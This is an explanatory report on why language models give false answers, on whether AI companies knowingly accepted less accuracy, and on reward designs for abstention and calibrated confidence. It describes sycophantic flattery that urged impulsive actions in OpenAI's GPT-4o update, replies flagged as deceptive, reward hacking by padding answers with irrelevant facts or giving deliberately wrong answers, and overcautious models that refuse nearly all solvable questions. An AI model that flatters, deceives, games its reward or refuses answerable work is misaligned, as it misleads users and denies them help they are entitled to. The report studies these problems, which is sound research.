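In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater draw on Harry Frankfurt to argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word because language models are, in an important way, indifferent to the truth of their outputs. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* uses politicians to explain how this differs from lying. A politician who lies wants people to believe something he knows is false, while one who bullshits may not know what is true and just wants to sound competent. Frankfurt also thought that a bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is doing, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. This condition is harder for a model to meet because it requires an intention.

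*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks and colleagues, argues that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent, and that the real danger is AI that simulates expertise without logical grounding.

The experiments can't settle whether a model is an agent, but they are some evidence against the strongest claim of indifference. If Claude were completely indifferent to whether it knew the answer, changing its "known answer" features should not have changed whether it replied. The evidence is limited because familiarity is not the same as truth. "Bullshit" fits better when a model's claims stop tracking its own estimates of what is true, as Liang and colleagues' index suggests happened after training for user satisfaction.

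The word "lie" fits some of the MASK results if a model's consistent answer counts as its belief. Intention is harder to show, because Ren and colleagues built it into the situations and did not test for it. A model that changed its false statements depending on what its listener could check would be better evidence of intention. A trained tradeoff could produce all three kinds of falsehood, so choosing the right word for a falsehood doesn't help a developer decide which reward to change.

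### How many false answers come from something other than missing knowledge?

Missing knowledge explains only a minority of leading models' failures to supply facts found on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored about 84 to 94 percent of the facts they couldn't reliably supply without reasoning, and roughly 70 to 85 percent of those they couldn't reliably supply even with it.

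These figures are shares of facts, not of false answers, and the standard for recalling a fact was strict. Missing knowledge probably causes a larger share of everyday errors, which also involve recent events and subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly or not at all.

A stored fact is of little use if the model can't retrieve it when it has to answer. Signs of doubt are more relevant to whether the model could have abstained. One such sign is a different answer on a second attempt, which Kalai and colleagues found for between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers in their test.

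The share of falsehoods that contradict a model's own reasoning is probably much smaller. Even if every reply that OpenAI's monitor flagged as deceptive contained a major factual error, flagged replies would make up only about a fifth of o3's replies with such errors on typical ChatGPT prompts, and less than half of gpt-5-thinking's. The real shares are probably lower, because many flagged replies may have involved citations or actions rather than facts.

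These figures don't measure how many false answers a reward caused. A model may answer despite a sign of doubt because training rewarded it for answering, or because training never taught it to use that sign. Only a reversal test could distinguish these explanations.

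## Have AI companies knowingly accepted less accuracy?

OpenAI has openly shortened its models' thinking time because users like quick replies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released models that had given more wrong answers than earlier ones in the company's own tests. But no public document appears to show that a company concluded a training reward would make its model less accurate and used it anyway. The best-documented decision is OpenAI's release of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but OpenAI's account of it gives no figures on factual errors.

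### Helpfulness first in training

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, it had to decide whether to prioritize helpfulness or truthfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write sample replies and rank the model's outputs. The researchers wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. They had the contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data, including the rankings used to train the reward model, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

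The researchers made this choice knowingly, but that doesn't necessarily mean they chose to accept false statements. Their example of a conflict is a user who asks for something harmful. For most factual questions, the helpful answer is also the true one, so the order of priorities makes no difference. It matters when, for example, a contractor has to choose between a full reply with a doubtful detail and a less complete one without it.

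InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3, the model it started from. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. But GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so the comparison can't show how InstructGPT would have done if the contractors had put truthfulness first throughout.

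Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that RLHF lowered the model's scores below GPT-3's on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the pretraining task into the reinforcement learning. The contractors liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without the mixing.

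### What OpenAI wrote when it launched ChatGPT

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) listed plausible but wrong answers first among the chatbot's limitations and gave three reasons why they were hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
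- The people who wrote sample replies drew on what they knew, but the ideal reply depends on what the model knows.

The point about caution shows that OpenAI knew from the start about a tradeoff between errors and right answers, and it released a model that still made things up. The post doesn't include the numbers needed to judge whether this was a bad choice. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it gave almost ten more wrong answers for each extra right one. If caution would have worked that well in 2022, OpenAI gave up a lot of reliability for a few right answers. But the older model may have been much worse at telling which of its answers were right, so caution would have lost more right answers for each error it prevented.

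OpenAI also knew that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It blamed this preference for ChatGPT's wordiness but did not connect it with errors.

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT makes errors. According to The Decoder, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote soon after the launch that it was a mistake to use ChatGPT for important tasks and that it was unsuited to answering factual questions reliably. OpenAI still warns users on a help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong. These warnings prove that OpenAI expected false answers, but not that it could have prevented them, since a company would publish the same warning whether it couldn't fix the problem or had decided not to.

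### A ranking without scores

OpenAI's written policy is against trading accuracy for confidence. It sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

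The Spec also forbids white lies told to make a user feel better. Under its guidelines, the facts in an answer shouldn't change with the user's phrasing, and a model that lacks confidence should use a tool, hedge or explain that it can't answer confidently.

A developer could follow OpenAI's ranking and still train a model that guesses a lot, because the ranking doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than the next. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0. Any negative score for a wrong answer then fits the ranking. If a wrong answer scores −0.1, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9 percent. If a wrong answer scores −9, it should answer only when that chance is above 90 percent.

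OpenAI's examples in the Spec discourage both guessing and giving up. When a user asks for the MD5 hash (a string of characters that a program computes from a text) of the word "gremlin", the model should recommend a tool that can compute it. Giving a wrong hash breaks the rules even if the model adds "I believe". Replying "This question is too hard for me" to a difficult maths problem also breaks the rules, but giving a flawed solution while acknowledging a doubtful assumption is only a minor issue.

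OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering the whole Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 points, in the section on doing the best work, which includes avoiding factual errors. These scores are imperfect because an OpenAI model did the grading, the prompts were not weighted by importance, and OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models.

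OpenAI has since revised the document again. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how models should handle false premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its most sycophantic model. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

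One of these changes was the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A week after the release, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. With thumbs ratings, the person who judges the reply also wrote the prompt. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, suggesting that this overlap is probably what causes sycophancy.

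The automated tests OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

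OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

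By OpenAI's own account, the company had a vague warning and no measurement of the problem, and it gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts. That falls short of knowingly accepting less accuracy. The loss of accuracy is also hard to measure, because a test of factual questions wouldn't detect a model misleading a user by calling their weak business plan brilliant.

Lambert, an AI researcher, knew respected people in the field who thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. Lambert disagreed and blamed a simple error in training and evaluation. A company that checks perhaps hundreds of measurements before a release will find it hard to overrule them all because a few testers feel something is wrong. This explains how the model became sycophantic and why OpenAI missed the problem, but OpenAI still decided to release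 the model after hearing the testers' doubts.

### What employees told The New York Times

A later New York Times investigation suggested that the warning was less vague. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. According to the article, the April update was called HH inside the company. The table shows the sources of the article's main claims.

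| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly was an important measure | No source given, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described how OpenAI began tracking usage in 2023 |
| Test users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone reported that HH felt off | An unnamed member of that team |
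| That team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 | Four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's Slack |
| Some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was foreseen" | Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI |

According to this account, the tone team found HH too eager to continue the conversation and to validate the user with over-the-top language. If staff discussed this as sycophancy before the release, then some people at the company foresaw the problem, and OpenAI's description of a model that felt slightly off leaves out the most important part. But this part of the account relies on unnamed employees, and it conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

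Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include GG. The reporters say OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding, but they don't name a source for this motive. If they are right, this is the clearest case of OpenAI knowingly keeping a sycophantic model, and it did so partly to keep better accuracy in other subjects.

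GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was colder. In the October "Code Orange" message, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

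*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), quotes people involved in training who said GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on which of two replies users preferred. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices didn't improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. So the company seems to have known that this training could make a model more popular without making it more capable, which is different from knowing that it made the model less accurate.

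In a "code red" memo in December 2025, Altman then called for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions and for better speed, reliability and personalization, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that training for warmth can increase errors, but none of these reports includes a measurement of whether it did so in these models.

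### Releases despite worse results

OpenAI knew more about factual errors than about sycophancy because it had been measuring them. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had mostly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and that these tests had not directly blocked launches. For example, it released o3 alongside results showing that the model gave wrong answers about people twice as often as o1 did. The company didn't know why, so it can't have weighed the errors against the benefits of a particular reward. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which gave more right answers and more wrong ones, is a similar case.

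After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the measurements were imperfect and users liked the model. There are some signs that it became more willing to act. In June 2025, for example, it withdrew a week-old o4-mini update meant to improve the length of replies, after monitoring tools detected more content flags, though these flags were not about factual errors.

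The release of GPT-5.2 Thinking that December is a better test of the promise. On OpenAI's strict-format prompts with missing images, the model failed far more often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. Assuming OpenAI ran this test before the launch, it released the model despite the result. The company may have decided that better results elsewhere outweighed this one, which the promise allows. It doesn't appear to have announced stopping any launch because of hallucinations, though a company might not publicize such a decision.

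OpenAI has been more explicit about speed. In January 2026, it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. OpenAI said it was looking for "the best balance between answer quality and response speed". It evidently expected to lose some quality, at least on some questions, although it didn't publish how much. OpenAI made this tradeoff knowingly, but it did so by changing a setting rather than through training.

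At the same time, errors have been falling. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). In difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims. GPT-5.3 Instant was also supposed to be more accurate than its predecessor while using fewer unnecessary caveats.

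These improvements suggest that OpenAI cares about accuracy, but they don't rule out a tradeoff, because a company can reduce errors every year and still accept more of them than it has to. For example, a model's error rate might fall from 10 percent to 5 percent when a different reward would have brought it down to 3 percent.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's stated policy is stricter than OpenAI's in some respects. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. Honesty is not one of the constitution's few absolute rules, but Anthropic writes that it comes close. Claude should basically never lie or deceive, even with white lies, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic generally ranks ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict.

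The constitution doesn't require Claude to abstain whenever it is uncertain, because Anthropic also sees a real downside to unhelpful replies. The policy also doesn't guarantee that models follow it, since Mythos 5.1 will still assert some known falsehoods when instructed to in a system prompt.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for its chatbots' replies. One reply it allowed told a person with advanced colon cancer that the disease is typically treated with healing crystals. The document acknowledged that this was wrong but permitted it because Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate. This is unusually direct evidence that a company knew its rules allowed false answers. However, the document set limits on harmful content, so it doesn't show that Meta rewarded such replies in training or gained anything from them. *FTC investigates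 OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*, by Jacobs, reports that Meta said the documents misrepresented its standards, although public criticism had focused on rules about romantic conversations with minors.

There is less evidence about Google and xAI. Google has refused to disclose how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates, which could mean that the rate is high, that it is hard to compare with other models' rates, or that Google never measured it. The hallucination rate of xAI's models fell sharply after Grok 4, so the company did not have to accept the earlier rate for long, but no public evidence shows whether it had chosen that rate or overlooked it.

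### Would users leave a model that often says "I don't know"?

If companies do tolerate false answers, the most obvious motive is competition for users. Wei Xing, an academic at the University of Sheffield, made this argument in The Conversation in September 2025, in response to OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate. Xing predicted that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30 percent of questions. Estimating confidence also takes extra computing power, which Xing thought worthwhile in fields such as medicine and finance, but not for a free chatbot that answers millions of everyday questions.

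The 30 percent figure matters a great deal to this argument, and a model might not have to abstain nearly that often. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies are wrong, which is close to the rate of major errors that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking on typical prompts. Suppose too that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the best probe in Orgad and colleagues' study, which scored 0.85 on trivia. Using the same two bell curves as before, the result depends on how much doubt the model needs before it declines to answer:

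| Policy | Wrong replies withheld (of 50) | Right replies withheld (of 950) | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline on slight doubt | 38 | 220 | 26% |
| Decline on moderate doubt | 21 | 48 | 7% |
| Decline on strong doubt | 10 | 10 | 2% |

The most cautious policy comes close to Xing's figure and withholds almost six right answers for each error it prevents. But a developer could remove about two fifths of the errors by declining 7 percent of questions. In many of these cases, a model could also search the web or hedge, which would probably annoy users less than a refusal.

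The available usage data are consistent with Xing's argument but don't test it. The four employees who spoke to The New York Times recalled that people came back more often to a flattering model. OpenAI reduced "dead ends" and caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback. It also shortened thinking time because of user preferences. Users seem to like warmth, speed and answers with few caveats, but the data don't show what they do when a model admits that it doesn't know a fact. OpenAI could find out by giving two groups of users versions of a model that differ only in how often they abstain, but no company seems to have published such a test.

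A company's incentive also depends on how many errors users notice, because everyone notices an "I don't know". In an invented example, a refusal causes a user 1 unit of trouble and a wrong answer causes 5. The user is then better off with a refusal whenever the model's chance of being right is below 80 percent. Suppose that the company loses goodwill in the same proportions, but only for errors that users notice. If they notice one error in ten, even an answer that is certain to be wrong loses the company an average of 0.5 units of goodwill, compared with 1 for a refusal, so the company would never want the model to refuse. If they notice half of the errors, the company would want a refusal whenever the chance of being right is below 60 percent.

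This suggests that the commercial pressure to guess is weaker when customers can check the work. A programmer usually finds out when code doesn't run, but someone who asks about a medieval treaty may never learn that the date was wrong. Anthropic, which sells heavily to programmers and businesses, led the first AA-Omniscience results because its models hallucinated less. By August 2026, its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures cited in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

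Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently didn't stop it from growing. But much of that growth came from its coding tools, and some of its later models abstain less often. OpenAI could also have missed its target for many reasons other than false answers.

If Kalai and colleagues are right about accuracy scores, a company might reject a more honest model because of its scores before any user tries it. Users' dislike of such models may therefore not be the main obstacle to releasing them.

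### Investigations by the Federal Trade Commission

Internal test results and emails could show what companies expected before they released a model, and US regulators have begun to demand documents. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas followed several cases in which the companies' AI models broke into websites. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also asked for some of the companies' marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

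Neither report mentions false answers. Accuracy could still become relevant if a company's marketing materials claimed more reliability than its own tests showed, but there is no sign so far that the FTC is pursuing this.

In September 2025, as part of an earlier inquiry, the FTC ordered OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and several smaller companies to provide information about their chatbots. Its main concern was harm to children and teenagers, as Jacobs reports, but it also asked how the companies make money from user engagement, which is closer to the commercial argument. Their answers could show whether any of them had measured how training for engagement affected accuracy.

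## Can training reduce false answers without making models less useful?

In several experiments on open models, researchers more than halved wrong answers by changing the reward, and the models still gave about as many right answers as before, so at least part of the tradeoff is avoidable. Some of it usually remains, because a model that learns to abstain also withholds guesses that would have been right. Other remedies make replies slower, and badly designed rewards have produced models that refuse almost every question.

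### Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Llama 3.1 model on the same factual questions with two different rewards. The first reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions, averaged over four sets of questions.

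| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With retrieved documents* | | | |
| Original | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-outcome reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| *Without documents* | | | |
| Original | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Three-outcome reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The model trained with the three-outcome reward made over 60 percent fewer errors than the original model, both with and without documents. Its accuracy was one point lower without documents and almost seven points higher with them.

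The two trained copies differed only in their reward, so comparing them is a reversal test, and it shows a tradeoff. The copy rewarded only for right answers was six to eight points more accurate, but its error rate was 29 points higher with documents and 43 points higher without them. Only about one in five of its extra answers was right with documents, and about one in eight without.

The error rate of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, fell from 28.6 to 21.0 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 51 percent. GPT-5 got more of the same questions right than the trained Llama (about 65 percent), but also more wrong (about 28 percent). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* likewise reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Comparable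 experiments on the leading commercial models do not appear to be public.

### Choosing how cautious a model should be

A developer can adjust a model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on one set of questions, with documents provided. The last three columns are percentages of all questions.

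| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more right answers than errors.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same pattern when they varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead. They trained a small Qwen model on hard competition mathematics. With no penalty, it got 88.6 percent of the problems right and 11.4 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6 percent right and 6.25 percent wrong. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75 percent, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems and got about 63 percent right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about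 seven right answers for each error it prevented, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Mohamadi and colleagues used more computing time to recover the right answers that cautious models had lost. They gave each problem to the most cautious model first and, each time a model abstained, passed the problem to a less cautious one. This chain, which left out the model trained without a penalty, got 88.5 percent of problems right and 6.9 percent wrong. It matched that model's accuracy with 40 percent fewer errors, but used an average of 1.53 queries per problem instead of one.

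Training a separate model for each level of caution would be inconvenient, so they also tried training one model with the penalty stated in the prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Eleven leading commercial models were even less responsive, typically abstaining less than 1 percent of the time on school maths and on medical and science exams, even when told of penalties as high as 100. Kalai and colleagues got better results by stating the penalty on obscure factual questions, perhaps because models have less reason to be confident about those than about exam problems.

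### When models refuse too much

R-Tuning, an older method, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions that it can't answer. Wei and colleagues tested a version that trained the model to give this reply to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting Llama model refused to answer 91.3 percent of a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83 percent to 2.4 percent. The model trained with their own three-outcome reward instead got 84.6 percent of the same problems right and made fewer errors than the original model.

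But that method also failed when the answer checker was poor. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96 percent of questions and answered almost none correctly. The simple check may have caused this by rejecting right answers because of their wording, which would make answering seem riskier than it is.

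Large penalties are also risky. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, and with a penalty of 20 it learned to abstain on all of them. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of even the easy puzzles at one stage of training, but later on only about 10 percent of them. A developer who stopped training at that earlier stage would have had a useless model.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on half of its questions and a 10 percent chance on the rest, and that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Answering scores an average of 0.6 on the easy questions and −2.6 on the hard ones, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But answering everything loses 1 point per question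 on average, so training first lowers the model's general tendency to answer. If the same internal setting controls that tendency for both kinds of question, the model stops answering the easy ones too.

Once the model rarely answers, it gets little feedback that could teach it to start answering again. Developers usually rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent extreme changes, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect weakens at the same rate as the reward's. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve suggests that the model is improving.

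The GRPO algorithm can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. It usually subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. If one attempt in a group of eight gives a wrong answer and the other seven abstain, the wrong answer's final score is about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the algorithm trains the model as if the penalty were 1, whatever its actual size, so the model learns to answer once it is more than 50 percent confident.

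Within ten training updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A larger model also collapsed but later began to recover, though they ran that test only once. Their proof describes a simplified model and doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters control both whether the model answers and what it says. Collapse is a risk of penalizing errors, but Wei and colleagues' successful runs show that it doesn't always happen.

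A common complaint about this kind of training is that it makes models refuse too often. *KARL* (2026) notes that explicitly teaching models to abstain reduces hallucinations but still causes excessive refusals and lowers overall accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful by also rewarding the model for how well it clarifies the problem after abstaining on an unanswerable question. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model maintained its performance on answerable questions.

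### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, devised a reward for this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is correctness minus the squared error in confidence:

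*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Suppose the answer has a true chance *p* of being right. The model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise, so its average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best report is the true probability, which scores *p*² on average. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if it reports 30 percent, but −0.27 if it reports 90 percent. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

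Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen model with this reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and repeated the experiment with mathematics. The calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
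|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Five other sets, after maths training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and confidence became much more reliable, although calibration errors of 21 and 25 points on unfamiliar questions are still large. The main drawback was slower responses. On HotpotQA, the average output grew from 92 to 249 tokens because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, the average output fell to 113 tokens and the calibration error rose only to 9 points.

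The choice of penalty matters because some penalties can reward deliberately wrong answers. Forecasters also use a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. For any given answer, a model still scores best by reporting its true confidence. But a model with a 30 percent chance of being right would score an average of −0.31 by answering honestly, and 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a simple prediction game, a model trained with this penalty gave such answers on nearly every turn. This didn't happen on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 percent.

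RLCR trains a model to state its confidence accurately, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model reports that confidence, its expected score is *p*². For any *p* above zero, that is higher than the zero it would get for "I don't know". For the model to abstain when its confidence is below *t*, abstaining would have to score *t*², or 0.25 for a threshold of 50 percent. Alternatively, the developer can hide any answer whose confidence is too low. Che and colleagues recommend a version of this, because the model never learns to stop answering and the developer can set a different threshold for each use.

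Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested whether filtering a model's answers works as well as training it to abstain. They trained three open models only to answer correctly, then used a probe on each model's internal activity to withhold the least reliable answers. At the same share of questions answered, the filtered models' error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of models trained to abstain with TruthRL, although TruthRL did at least as well in 10 of the 27 comparisons. The filter's advantage over R-Tuning, another method of training models to abstain, was 8.1 points.

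This is because TruthRL was not especially good at choosing when to abstain. About 84 percent of the questions it abstained on were ones the original model would have got wrong. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same figure when they filtered the original model's answers by how much repeated answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL still did better than that filter because it gave better answers, but ordinary training for accuracy also improves answers. Such training often weakened the models' own signs of confidence, but a probe fitted to the trained model could still separate most right answers from wrong ones.

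A developer can therefore reward right answers in training and still reduce errors if it filters the answers by confidence afterwards. Whether to filter is a separate decision from how to train. But filtering depends on a good measure of confidence. When Mohamadi and colleagues filtered answers by the confidence a model stated in words, filtering did worse than training with a penalty for wrong answers whenever errors counted against the model.

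### Longer answers

Accuracy is harder to reward in a biography or an explanation, because a single reply may contain dozens of claims. In an early attempt, *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary post-training often made models state more false facts, partly because it taught them unfamiliar material. They accounted for factual accuracy both when the model imitated sample replies and when it learned from preferences. The model's replies became more factual, and it followed instructions just as well.

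Reinforcement learning can go further, but it also gives the model more opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward. If the reward is the share of claims that search results support, a model can get a perfect score by making one safe claim instead of fifty. If the reward also rises with the number of supported claims, the model can add true statements that nobody asked for. In an early experiment reported in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

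Their solution was a reward with three parts. If a reply has *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first part measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance. *R* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the reply to the original model's and 0 if not. λ and μ set the weights. The logarithm makes each extra fact add less than the one before. The table shows averages over six tests for a small Llama 3.1 model.

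| Reward | Supported claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply | Precision (%) | Preferred to original by AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
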